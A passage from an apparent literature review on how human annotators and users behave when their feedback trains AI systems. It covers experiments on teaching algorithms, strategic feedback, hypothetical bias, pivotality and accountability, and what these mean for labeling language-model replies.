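| Current pair only | Yes | 32 | 58 |

Dictators did not behave detectably differently when they knew the algorithm would decide for strangers. They became much less selfish only when the algorithm's future choices might leave them with the receiver's share.

The chance that a dictator would end up with the receiver's share was too small for self-interest to explain this result. In the group with the extra payment and the swap, only 10 percent of a dictator's expected pay came from points given to the receiver, compared with 25 percent in the group with a swap and no future pair. Dictators who cared only about money should have been more selfish in the first group, but dictators in that group were less selfish. Klockmann and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people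 choose fairer rules when they do not know which position they will occupy. However, the difference between the two groups with a swap was not statistically significant under the researchers' strictest corrections for running many tests, although the 25-point gap between the two groups with an extra payment was.

The dictators who might have to swap also took longer over each choice, averaging 13.9 seconds compared with 9.9 seconds when there was the same extra payment but no risk of a swap. This fits the idea that they were thinking about consequences, whereas people in the later Treiman experiments seem to have ignored the consequences of their choices.

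Treiman's and Klockmann's teams made different comparisons, which partly explains why only Treiman's participants made sacrifices for strangers. Treiman's control group did not know about any training. All of Klockmann's dictators knew that they were training an algorithm, including the group whose algorithm affected only the current pair. If simply knowing about training makes people behave more fairly, it would have done so in all five of Klockmann's groups, and comparing them could not have revealed the effect.

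The two teams' results largely agree on the question they both tested. Once people knew they were training an AI, Treiman's participants behaved much the same whether they or strangers would encounter it. Klockmann's dictators also behaved much the same whether or not strangers were affected. The teams differ mostly in how they interpret this. Treiman and her co-authors think people want AI to treat everyone fairly, while Klockmann's team thinks people disregard others until they are at risk themselves.

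The roles also differed in that teaching was more expensive and less enjoyable for dictators. Refusing a low offer costs a fraction of a cent, and punishing someone who is being greedy can be satisfying. A dictator who wants to set a generous example has to hand over money she feels she has earned, and participants in Frankfurt went home with about €13 on average.

Klockmann's participants also had less reason to think that an algorithm needed better examples. They were told that it would be trained to predict what the dictator would have chosen, so a dictator who wanted it to represent her correctly only had to choose as she normally would. Treiman's participants did not know how their AI would learn. They may have thought that, like a child, it would become greedy if nobody objected to greed.

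Finally, Klockmann's groups were small, with 34 dictators in each. Sharing the algorithm with a future pair raised the proportion of selfish choices by about 2 percentage points, but the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 15. The study could easily have missed a modest wish to set strangers a good example.

### Feedback as a message to an algorithm

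Ultimatum offers and divided points are fairly unlike the feedback people give every day. Treiman has said she got the idea for her experiments from her own social media feed, where she swipes quickly past some videos so that she sees fewer like them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people do this with music.

Their paper sets out the reasoning in a simple model. A naive user responds to each recommendation in whatever way she enjoys most at the time. A strategic user chooses the responses that give her the most enjoyment in total over *T* recommendations:

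*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₜ, where *t* = *T*.

When *T* is 1, there are no later recommendations to influence, so the two users behave alike. Suppose someone would get 3 units of enjoyment from a cat video, but expects that watching it would fill her next ten recommendations with cats, each worth 1 unit less to her than what she would otherwise have seen. The naive user watches the video, while the strategic user skips it because she would gain 3 units now and lose 10 later. A company that took the skip as a sign that she dislikes cat videos would be mistaken.

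Cen and her co-authors built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs, and recruited 750 people to use it. They analyzed the results for 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The player selected songs at random, so nothing participants did could affect what they heard next.

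In the second session, some participants were told that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and a third group was told neither. People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most gave an average of 11.7 of them, compared with 6.4 among those who believed that listening time mattered most. The songs came from the same pool and the buttons worked the same way, so the difference came from what people believed about the algorithm.

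The researchers also varied what participants had to gain. Half expected to receive personal recommendations at the end, and the rest thought the study was about what music people in general like. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to tell the algorithm more about their tastes. Expecting recommendations led to 4.7 extra likes and dislikes among people who often used music services and 1.5 among people who rarely did, as one would expect if frequent users cared more about good recommendations.

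Personal benefit made a difference here but not in Treiman's experiments, perhaps because the tasks differed. Pressing a button for every song is a chore, and people will probably do more of it for their own playlist than for a survey of public taste. In Treiman's task, refusing an unfair offer took no more effort than accepting it.

These counts show that people gave more feedback, but not that the feedback was misleading. Someone who likes 12 songs instead of 6 may enjoy all 12. What participants wrote afterwards is better evidence. During the study, one participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, to get more punk music, and explained, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm." Others said that they withhold likes from songs they enjoy because they don't want to hear a series of similar ones.

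About 47 percent of participants described doing something like this on the services they normally use. This figure is rough, since Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the share varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of people sending signals to an algorithm, which may have encouraged participants to remember doing so themselves.

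The Blink-182 listener gave a thumbs-up to a song they didn't enjoy, as an instruction to play more like it. An algorithm that treats likes as a record of enjoyment would wrongly conclude that the listener enjoyed the song. A developer who collects thumbs-up data from a chatbot has the same problem. A user may press the button because the answer was good, or because it was a poor answer of a kind she wants to see more often, such as a clumsy first attempt at a joke.

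### Pleasing the researchers or looking good to them

Participants in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and try to help. A participant who reads "Offer used to train AI" 24 times may reasonably conclude that the researchers want her to set a good example. Doing so would have cost Treiman's participants about 5 cents, so even a weak wish to please could account for the results. Each participant saw only one version of the experiment, which made it harder to guess what the researchers were comparing, but she could still suspect that fairness mattered without knowing about the other version.

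Cen's team argues that this cannot be the main explanation for its results. Participants who learned that the algorithm used listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people given no information, although their instructions never mentioned likes. Those who expected recommendations also clicked more often on controls the instructions did not mention, such as pause and rewind. Both findings are good reasons to doubt that people were simply obeying hints. They are weaker evidence against a general wish to be helpful, because a helpful participant would also stop pressing buttons that she thought the algorithm ignored.

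People may also behave better because they feel watched, and the webcam picture in Treiman's first experiments could have had that effect. According to GovTech, the researchers removed the picture in one of the 2024 experiments, and people still refused more unfair offers. But the participants knew that an AI would study their answers, so they may still have felt somewhat watched.

That feeling can cost people money. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants earned money for correct answers and could follow recommendations from an AI. Some learned that a member of the research team would review how much they used the AI, though the review did not affect their pay. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, 79 percent of the other participants followed its recommendation, and the rate was about 7 percentage points lower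 among those under review. Those under review also got fewer answers right. None of the participants were teaching the AI.

Another possibility is that any mention of AI makes refusal feel more acceptable. People judge it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a person, according to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026). This probably doesn't explain Treiman's results, because her participants accepted offers from people and from the AI about equally often.

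An experiment could separate teaching from these other explanations by changing what the AI learns from the same answer. Researchers might tell some participants that an AI will copy their answers, and others that it will work out which offers earn it the most money. The two groups should answer differently if people are teaching, but not if they only want to look fair. Treiman and colleagues propose research along these lines and expect people to adapt to the AI's strategy. Cen's comparison of likes with listening time comes closest to such a test so far, and people did adapt. That makes it better evidence of teaching than the ultimatum games, which get more attention because people gave up money in them.

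### What a teaching annotator would do

None of these experiments involved rating a language model's answers. Treiman's participants responded to offers made to them, and Cen's chose music they would have to listen to. An annotator usually judges an answer to someone else's question, so she has less personal reason to steer the model.

On the other hand, an annotator on a flat fee loses nothing by steering the model. She earns the same whether she marks the cautious reply about ibuprofen "slightly better" or "much better", so she can exaggerate if she wants the model to be more careful with medical questions. By contrast, Treiman's participants gave up a little money with every refusal, and the listeners who skipped songs lost some enjoyment.

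Most annotators who compare AI answers can tell that they are helping to train or test an AI, so they resemble Klockmann's dictators, who all knew about the training, more than Treiman's control group. If knowing about training changes how people judge, it has probably already affected these annotators' labels. Reminding them that millions of people will use the model might then add little. Telling the dictators about a future pair also added little, though that experiment was too small to settle the matter. Many chatbot users, by contrast, may not think about training when they press a thumbs-up button, so a notice explaining what the company does with their feedback could change how they use the button.

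People who try to teach a model will choose their feedback based on how they think it learns. Suppose a user asks about ibuprofen and gets the friendly reply, which she knows to be incomplete. She might press thumbs-down to teach the model to mention blood pressure. But if she fears that the model will learn to avoid medical questions altogether, she may not rate the reply, just as some music listeners avoid pressing "like" on songs they enjoy. Two users with the same opinion of the reply but different beliefs about how the model learns would then give the company different feedback.

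People who want to teach a model can also set it a better example than they normally would, which is not always what the developer needs. In the newspaper report that GovTech reprinted, Treiman said that people training a self-driving car might drive with unusual care. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car trained on such careful driving could be more dangerous than one that had seen how people really drive. Similarly, an annotator for a language model might reward warnings that she would skip if she were the user. Her labels would reflect her sincere view of how an AI should answer, but they would be a poor guide to which answer she would find useful.

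Developers could find out how common this is by asking annotators first how good the reply is for this user, and then, separately, what they would want the model to do differently next time. Annotators who can put the lesson in the second answer have less reason to exaggerate in the first.

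## Whether raters believe that one label makes a difference

People have little reason to teach a model, or to rate it carefully, if they think their feedback will not affect it. An annotator's choice between two replies about ibuprofen may be one of tens of thousands in the training data, and a user's thumbs-down may be one of millions. Economists use "pivotality" to mean the probability that one person's answer changes the result, and they call a question "consequential" if the person answering believes her answer may affect something she cares about.

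A developer can honestly tell annotators that their labels have consequences, but not that a single label is likely to have a large effect. Some economists think that any chance of influence is enough to make people answer truthfully. If they are right, the developer needs only to convince annotators that someone will use their labels. But that assurance may have very little effect on their answers if people respond to the size of the chance.

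### What people say they would pay

Much of the evidence comes from surveys about public goods such as clean rivers. These goods have no market price, so governments often have to ask people how much they value them. Such valuations became urgent after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a figure on the damage to Alaska's coast. But respondents who don't have to pay may name a larger sum than they would actually pay, which is the original example of hypothetical bias.

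Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 83 comparisons between stated and actual payments from 28 studies. On average, people said they would pay 2.6 times what they actually paid. The median ratio was only 1.35; a few extreme results, including a ratio of 25, account for much of the higher average. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, found similar ratios in 462 comparisons from 87 studies, with a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. In a typical comparison, then, people overstate what they would pay by a third or so, and in a minority they overstate it by much more.

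People's statements about what they would pay were less reliable for larger sums. Murphy and colleagues estimate that people who say they would pay $10 will pay about $10, while those who say $32.50 will pay about half that. Holt and Laury similarly found that imagined choices between lotteries were wrong only for large prizes. But the estimate for small sums depends on the statistical model. The simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted predicts that people who say $7.18 will pay only $3.89.

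One way researchers have tried to reduce the bias is to persuade respondents that their answers matter. Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed 131 studies in *Understanding hypothetical bias* and found that this helped. It cut the bias by 95 percent, according to a news release about their work, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). That figure probably rests on few experiments, since only 17 of the comparisons that Atozou and colleagues collected explicitly asked respondents whether their answers would have consequences. Crane also describes the technique as emphasizing the importance and value of honest answers, which could make people more honest without changing what they believe about their influence.

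### Why any chance might be enough

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, used standard economic theory to work out how a rational person would answer a survey. Suppose a government asks whether it should clean up a lake and charge every household $50. The clean lake is worth $80 to one respondent, so she would be $30 better off if the plan went ahead. If her "yes" makes the plan 1 percentage point more likely, it is worth 30 cents to her. If it makes the plan one in a million more likely, it is worth three-thousandths of a cent. In general, the value of saying yes is

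*p* × (*v* − *c*),

where *p* is the increase in the plan's chances, *v* is what the lake is worth to her and *c* is the cost. The result is positive whenever *v* is greater than *c*, however small *p* is. She should say yes if she wants the plan at that price and no if she doesn't.

But when *p* is exactly zero, "yes" and "no" are worth the same to her, and the theory can't predict which she will choose. In an early draft printed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), Carson, Groves and Mark Machina reject the common assumption that people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain or lose. People may well do so, but economic theory doesn't imply that they will.

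For this reason, Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, object to the idea of hypothetical bias. Most experiments on it compare real payments with answers to questions that participants know will have no effect. Carson and Groves call these experiments "completely useless" for judging ordinary surveys, because nobody would pay for a survey and then plainly ignore its results. They point out that polls taken shortly before elections and referendums predict the votes well. Surveys do overstate what people will donate or spend on new products, but the theory predicts that too. Someone who says she would buy a new product makes it more likely to reach the shops, and she can still decide not to buy it. Real donations are also a poor standard for comparison, because people may give less than the cause is worth to them and hope that others will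 pay.

The argument has conditions, which Carson and Groves admit are often hard and sometimes impossible to meet. One is that the respondent will have to pay if the plan goes ahead. She must also believe the description, because someone who expects the real cost to be $100 is answering a question about a different plan. Finally, there must be only two options. Suppose she likes plan C best, then leaving the lake alone, then plan B. If she thinks C has no chance, she may vote to leave the lake alone so that B doesn't win. Her vote would be rational, but a researcher who took it literally would be wrong about which option she likes best.

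A plain choice between two replies comes fairly close to these conditions. An annotator who wants a model to mention blood pressure can do no better than to choose the reply that mentions it. On a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", however, someone who wants more influence can exaggerate. If the company also uses her labels to decide whether to keep her on, she has to consider what it wants to see. An annotator who votes for longer warnings also won't be the one who has to read them, whereas the respondent who says yes to the lake accepts the tax.

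### Votes that only might count

Researchers have tested the theory by holding votes with a known chance of taking effect. Participants vote on whether everyone should pay for a public good, and a random draw then determines whether the experimenters carry out the result. If Carson and Groves are right, people should vote the same way at any chance above zero.

The results are mixed. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor found in 1998 that votes with a chance of taking effect resembled binding ones only when that chance was high. In a field experiment that Craig Landry and John List reported in 2007, purely hypothetical votes differed from real ones, but votes that might count did not differ detectably. A short speech warning people that respondents tend to overstate also brought hypothetical votes close to real ones. In *Consequentiality* (2014), Carson, Groves and List describe another field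 vote on a public good, with results consistent with the theory.

These researchers told participants the odds, which respondents in an ordinary survey have to guess. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) describes a field experiment in which some participants made decisions that committed them to pay, while others answered questions with no direct financial consequences. Each person made a series of choices, as annotators do. The results suggest that people can answer truthfully without a financial commitment, as long as they think they have "more than a weak chance of influencing policy".

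That is a stricter requirement than any chance at all. It also depends on what respondents believed, which the researchers could not assign at random. People who expect the government to listen may differ in other ways, such as taking surveys more seriously. All these experiments also concern chances that people can picture, such as the outcome of a draw or the attention of a government department. An annotator's chance of changing a model with one label may be thousands of times smaller.

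### What an honest label is worth

Suppose an annotator has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing how a model answers questions about painkillers, and the improvement would be worth $1,000 to her. Perhaps someone in her family relies on the model for medical advice. An honest and accurate label is then worth

$1,000 ÷ 100,000 = $0.01.

If she values her time at $20 an hour, a cent is worth less than two seconds of it. Spending ten minutes on the drugs instead of rushing the label in thirty seconds costs her over $3. For the benefit to herself to justify that, she would need about a 1 in 300 chance of changing the model.

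Carson and Groves's theory doesn't deal with this problem. It shows that the truthful answer is best for a person who already knows what she thinks, but it doesn't cover whether finding out is worth the trouble. An annotator who has read both replies and has no other motive should still choose the better one, even with only a cent at stake. But almost any other motive would outweigh that cent. If choosing the harsher answer about a politician she dislikes gives her satisfaction worth even two cents to her, she does better by choosing it.

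The calculation changes if she cares about other people. Suppose a million users will ask about painkillers, and a better answer is worth $1 to each of them. A 1 in 100,000 chance of improving all those answers is worth $10 to them in total. If she cares about a stranger's dollar a tenth as much as her own, that chance is worth $1 to her, enough to pay for three minutes' work. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made a similar argument about elections in 2007. A bigger electorate makes each vote less likely to decide the result, but the result also affects more people, so someone who votes for the public good may have as much reason to vote in a large country as in a small one.

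Annotators may not reason like this. In the 2022 experiment by Klockmann and his co-authors, dictators who knew that an algorithm would also decide for strangers were no more generous, although those groups were small.

Whether one annotator makes a difference also depends on whether the result is the label or the trained model. If a developer takes the majority verdict of three annotators, each of them decides the label whenever the other two disagree. If the other two each independently have a 70 percent chance of choosing reply A, they will disagree 42 percent of the time. So one annotator can easily determine the label on a pair of replies, even though that pair hardly affects the model.

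An annotator also supplies more than one label. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, so if they had shared the work equally, each would have supplied about 2.5 percent of the labels. HelpSteer3-Preference had more than 6,400 annotators, so an equal share would have been under 0.02 percent. An InstructGPT contractor who decided to favor cautious answers throughout might have had a noticeable effect, but she may never have thought about the combined effect of her labels while ranking one set of answers.

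### When influence shrinks, do people become more ethical?

Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, argue that voters behave more ethically when their votes matter less. They assume that people get some satisfaction from voting for what they believe is right, whatever the result. The selfish option, by contrast, benefits a voter only if her vote decides the election. She therefore votes ethically when

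*e* > *p* × *g*,

where *e* is the satisfaction of voting for the right thing, *g* is what she would gain if the selfish option won, and *p* is the chance that her vote decides.

Suppose a voter values the satisfaction of voting ethically at 20 cents and would earn $5 if the selfish option won. With a 1 in 5 chance of deciding the result, voting ethically costs her $1 on average, so she votes selfishly. With a 1 in 100 chance, it costs her 5 cents on average, so she votes ethically. She votes differently in the two elections even though her values are the same.

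To test this, Feddersen and colleagues held laboratory elections between a morally better option and one that paid the voters more. Voters could abstain, and the researchers varied the chance that a single vote would decide the result. The results were consistent with their prediction. Similarly, in experiments with committees, members with more voting power were more willing to support deceiving an outsider.

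Their theory also predicts that when votes hardly matter, people with only a material interest in the result have little reason to take part, so a larger share of those who still vote get a lot of satisfaction from expressing their values. An annotator has to label whatever the company sends her, but a chatbot user can ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user who knows that one click will change almost nothing may click only when she feels strongly. The developer would then get clicks mostly from users with something to express, which for some may be annoyance rather than an ethical view.

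### Or more selfish?

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about people who train an algorithm. They found that people became more selfish when their choices made up a smaller part of the training data.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) describe the experiment in detail in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, an earlier version of the same paper. The experiment follows the design of their study of future pairs, in which dictators in Frankfurt divided points 30 times and an algorithm trained on such choices made a 31st division. This time the groups differed mainly in how much of the algorithm's training data came from the dictator. The last column of the table again covers only choices in which the two players' interests conflicted.

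| Dictator's share of the training data | Whose pay the algorithm decided | Dictators | Selfish choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | Dictator's own pair | 34 | 66 |
| All of it | Another pair | 30 | 69 |
| Half, with one other dictator | Both dictators' pairs | 34 | 80 |
| 1 percent, with 99 other dictators | Dictator's own pair | 29 | 80 |

A dictator who supplied 1 percent of the data had less to gain from training the algorithm well, and that alone might have changed her behavior. Klockmann and colleagues included the second group to check whether it did. Someone else's choices trained the algorithm that decided for those dictators, so they could not affect their own pay through it. But they had full responsibility for another pair, and they were about as generous as the first group. The researchers conclude that shared responsibility gives people an excuse to be selfish.

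The first and last groups differ by 14 percentage points, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 26. The evidence became somewhat weaker when the researchers adjusted for gender, age and field of study. The first group's 34 people were also the comparison group in the study of future pairs, so if they happened to be unusually generous, both studies would be affected. That is less likely because the second group behaved similarly.

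Dictators who shared the training with one other person were as selfish as those who shared it with 99, although they had 50 times as much influence. Perhaps people respond less to how much influence they have than to whether they can share the blame. If so, telling annotators whether they are one of 40 or one of 6,400 would make little difference, because nearly all of them can already share the blame.

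Klockmann and colleagues also asked dictators in three of the groups to guess what an algorithm trained on other people's choices would do. Dictators who expected it to be selfish were more selfish themselves. This correlation was strong among those who trained an algorithm for another pair but not statistically significant among those who supplied 1 percent of the data. The researchers suggest that people who don't feel responsible have no need to tell themselves that others are just as bad. But each of these two groups had only about 30 dictators, so the difference in correlation could easily be due to chance.

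### Which experiment is closer to labeling

The two findings do not contradict each other, because the temptation to be selfish differed between the experiments. In the laboratory elections, a vote mattered only if it changed the result, so a voter had less to gain by being selfish as her vote became less likely to decide the election. In Frankfurt, the researchers paid out one of the dictator's own choices regardless of how the algorithm was trained, so a dictator with little influence over the algorithm could still take real money from the person she was paired with.

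Labeling resembles the Frankfurt experiment in that annotators know that a machine will learn from them and that many others are contributing. But a label on someone else's question usually brings the annotator nothing directly. It can affect her interests only through the model, as a vote affects a voter only through the result. This makes her more like a voter than a participant in the Frankfurt experiment, and Feddersen's theory suggests that she will endorse whichever reply she thinks a good person should.

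Her effort is different, because not looking up the drugs saves her the same amount of time whether her label has a large influence or none. Here she is closer to the dictator, who could keep the money in either case. If both results carry over to labeling, low pivotality would make annotators' verdicts more high-minded and less careful. An annotator in a hurry might choose the reply with more warnings because it seems responsible, without checking whether the warnings are true. She would happen to be right about the ibuprofen replies, but if the reply she chose warned against a safe combination of medicines, she would be teaching the model a mistake.

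Ordinary chatbot use can be closer to the Frankfurt experiment. A user who keeps talking to a model because it flatters her enjoys the flattery immediately, and the company may also learn from her behavior. She has little reason to give up that enjoyment to improve the training data when millions of other people also contribute to it.

Neither experiment asked anyone to judge a piece of text, so the comparison is only a guide to what researchers should look for. In *Social Preferences or Sacred Values?*, Chen and Schonger use a method that would help, varying the probability that a decision takes effect. Someone who cares only about consequences should choose the same way at any probability above zero, because a lower probability shrinks all the consequences in proportion, and so should someone who cares only about doing the right thing. If people's choices do change with the probability,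 they must be weighing the consequences against how they feel about the act itself.

A developer could test this by telling some annotators that all of their labels will enter the training data and others that a random tenth will, and then using the labels as described. It would also need to record how long people spend on each pair, since annotators who expect most of their labels to be ignored may work faster. If the labels differed even among people who took equal care, that would suggest that people use labels partly to express something.

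### What raters think happens to their labels

All of this depends on what raters believe, which researchers know very little about. Participants in the experiments learned how likely their choices were to count or how much of the training data they supplied, but annotators seldom get such information. They may suspect that the company throws some of their work away, and they would sometimes be right, since HelpSteer3-Preference discarded judgments that disagreed too much with others.

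Users probably know even less. Klockmann and colleagues cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of 900 people in five countries, in which 97 percent worried that companies were misusing their data, though people were unclear about what the companies collected. That survey was about consumer data in general and dates from 2015, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. People with that worry could believe almost anything about what a thumbs-up does. The music listeners in the experiment by Cen's team had definite ideas about how an algorithm would respond to them, but they were using a service that visibly adapts to each listener, whereas someone rating a chatbot's answer may never see any effect.

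Developers could ask annotators how likely they think it is that their labels will affect the model and, separately, their chances of further work. Researchers who run surveys about public goods often ask respondents how likely they think their answers are to influence policy, and some now ask separately whether respondents expect to have to pay. An annotator's two estimates may well differ. If she thinks that her labels do nothing to the model but determine whether the company keeps her, she has a strong reason to give the answers the company seems to want.

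## Whether having to answer for a judgment improves it

A developer can't promise an annotator that one label will change a model, but it can tell her that someone will ask her to explain the label. This kind of accountability is the easiest consequence for a labeling project to add because it requires neither a bonus nor an agreed right answer.

Suppose the annotator comparing the two replies about ibuprofen learns that a senior reviewer will check her choice. She may look up the drugs so she can defend her answer. She may instead work out which reply the reviewer would prefer and choose that one. Or she may choose the friendly reply on a first impression and then concentrate on defending it. Psychologists have observed all three reactions.

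### What makes people think harder

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces errors of judgment, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. In their account, people become more self-critical if they learn, before forming a judgment, that they will have to explain how they reached it to an audience whose views they don't know. People who know the audience's views tend to move towards them, and those who have already taken a position tend to defend it.

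Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested most of this in one experiment. They asked 325 people for their opinions on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and affirmative action. Some participants believed that their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. They were told that this person was consistently liberal, that the person was consistently conservative, or nothing about the person's politics. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts on each issue for five minutes before giving an opinion, and the other half gave their opinions first.

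The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of an issue got a 1, and someone who recognized two sides without connecting them got a 3.

| Who would hear the justification | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinions given first | Liberalism of opinions (1–7), thoughts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
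| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

Expecting to justify themselves led people to think in a more complex way only if they wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions and didn't know the other person's views. Even then, their average complexity score was about 2, some way short of clearly recognizing both sides. People who had already given their opinions thought more simply when they expected to justify themselves, apparently because they were collecting reasons why they were right.

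Participants who knew their partner's politics moved towards their partner's position, but only if they had written down their thoughts first. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected conformity to be a shortcut that needs no thought. They concluded that people had tried to see the issue as their partner would and had partly adopted that view. An annotator could likewise think hard about a label and still record the reviewer's opinion.

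Each of the eight groups had only about 40 people, and psychologists have learned to be wary of results from groups that small. But professionals have shown a similar tendency to conform. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with real staff from several agencies. It reports that accountability did not always lead them to emphasize the most accurate information, and could also lead them to emphasize what the people they answered to would accept.

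People who have to answer to an audience also try to find out what it thinks. Philip Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with their pollsters for this reason. An annotator can learn what a reviewer thinks from the guidelines and the reviewer's past corrections.

### When more thought makes a judgment worse

Tetlock said in the same interview with Beck that accountability nearly always affects how people decide, "but it's not always good". His own experiments found both good and bad effects. In the 1980s he found that people who expected to justify their views remembered the evidence in a legal case better and gave less weight to whatever they had read first. In a study by Tetlock and Kim, people who expected to justify their views predicted others' answers to a personality test more accurately and with less overconfidence.

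Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, then looked for a task in which the same careful thinking would do harm. They asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. A typical average was 3.0. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 31 or 3. Others also read facts that an earlier group had rated useless for predicting grades, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Half the students expected a recorded interview about how they had used the information.

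Students who expected no interview predicted grades 0.58 points from the average when they knew only Robert's study hours, and 0.32 points from it when they were also given useless facts. Among students who expected an interview, the useless facts reduced the difference from 0.62 to 0.11, which means they almost stopped using the one fact that mattered. Their notes suggest this happened because they read meaning into the useless facts. One student decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and another that his occasional sport was a sign of energy. Caution alone doesn't explain the result, because the accountable students made bolder predictions than the others when the extra facts were relevant and pointed the same way.

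A student might reasonably assume that experimenters include a fact for a reason, although Tetlock and Boettger had warned the students that the information might not be useful. Thinking harder made these students' predictions worse, even though they met the conditions Lerner and Tetlock later recommended. They knew about the interview in advance, they didn't know what the interviewer thought, and the questions would be about their reasoning.

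Language models' replies often include true but irrelevant material. If the cautious reply about ibuprofen also mentioned when the drug was invented, an annotator who expected questions about her rating might talk herself into counting that in the reply's favor, while an annotator under less pressure might have ignored it.

### Telling workers what their labels are for

Those experiments involved opinions and predictions. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, studied data labelers who did not know they were in an experiment. They hired 2,471 workers from the United States and India on Mechanical Turk to mark the 90 cells in each of a series of medical images. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9, and so on down to 2 cents, and workers could stop at any time.

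All the workers had the same task. One group watched a training video in which they were thanked and told that they were helping researchers identify tumor cells. Another group was told only to mark "objects of interest". The last group also got no explanation and was warned that their labels would not be kept.

| What workers were told | Labeled at least one image (%) | Labeled five or more (%) | Cells marked within two pixels of the center (%) |
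|---|---|---|---|
| They were marking tumor cells | 80.6 | 45.6 | 67.6 |
| Nothing about the purpose | 76.2 | 37.1 | 65.1 |
| Their work would be discarded | 72.3 | 34.3 | 61.4 |

Knowing about the tumors made people more willing to start and to keep going, but it did not reliably make them more accurate. Being told that the work would be discarded made people careless. It had no clear effect on how much they did, and its effect on their willingness fell just short of statistical significance.

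The last column averages over workers. When Chandler and Kapelner analyzed individual images instead, the gain from knowing the purpose shrank to 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the loss from discarding the work grew to 7.2 points. This suggests the loss was greatest among people who labeled many images, who matter most to a developer. The true loss may be larger, because more people in the discarded group left before labeling anything, and the researchers presume that those who left would have done worse work than those who stayed.

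People whose work was going to be thrown away had lost both a purpose and anyone who might check it. The missing check probably explains more of their carelessness, because they found the task about as meaningful as workers who had heard nothing about its purpose. In a survey at the end, the two groups rated its meaningfulness at 3.44 and 3.54 on a five-point scale, while workers who knew about the tumors gave it 4.37. Workers on Mechanical Turk normally risk a penalty for submitting bad work, but those whose work would be discarded no longer did. However, the survey reached only people who finished, and some workers in the group without an explanation had guessed that the objects were cells.

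This experiment comes closest to testing whether annotators need to believe that their labels count. Workers did worse when they knew for certain that their labels would not count. Most annotators are more like the workers who were told nothing, since they can assume that somebody wants the data. A developer who explains the purpose to them can expect more labels for the same money, but not much better labels. Workers who knew about the tumors accepted about $1.34 an hour, compared with $1.41 for those told nothing.

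Marking the center of a cell also takes care, and everyone would agree on the correct answer. Knowing the purpose could affect a value judgment differently, since concern for patients may make an annotator stricter.

### Asking annotators for reasons

Several labeling projects, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, already ask for reasons. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) measured the effect of asking in *Why Is That Relevant?*. They had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to particular searches, and compared the answers with those of trained assessors. Five workers judged each page in the ordinary way. In another version of the task, five workers per page also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support each judgment. Both versions paid five cents.

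Individual workers were right 65 percent of the time when they gave no reasons and 80 percent of the time when they did. Combining five workers' answers raised these figures to 86 and 92 percent. Workers who gave reasons also agreed more with one another, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.61 for those who didn't, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These figures aren't quite consistent. If single workers were right 65 percent of the time and the majority of five was right 86 percent of the time, the workers must have split on many pages, and their agreement could not have been much above 0.4. The scoring must differ between the measures, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but results were better on every measure when workers were asked for reasons.

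McDonnell and colleagues got this improvement without using the reasons. They suggest that having to find a supporting passage makes people reflect, and also discourages cheating, because inventing a plausible reason for a random answer takes about as much work as doing the task honestly. Careless workers may also have avoided a task that required more work for the same pay. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks eventually took only about two seconds longer per task when they had to give a reason (about 29 seconds rather than 27).

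In a third version, one worker gave a judgment and a supporting passage, and four others then confirmed or changed the judgment and explained why. Together, the reviewers corrected 82 percent of the first worker's mistakes and added no new ones. They also agreed with one another more than workers in the other two versions did. Some of that agreement may have come from starting with the same answer and passage, but reviewers who merely deferred would not have corrected so many mistakes.

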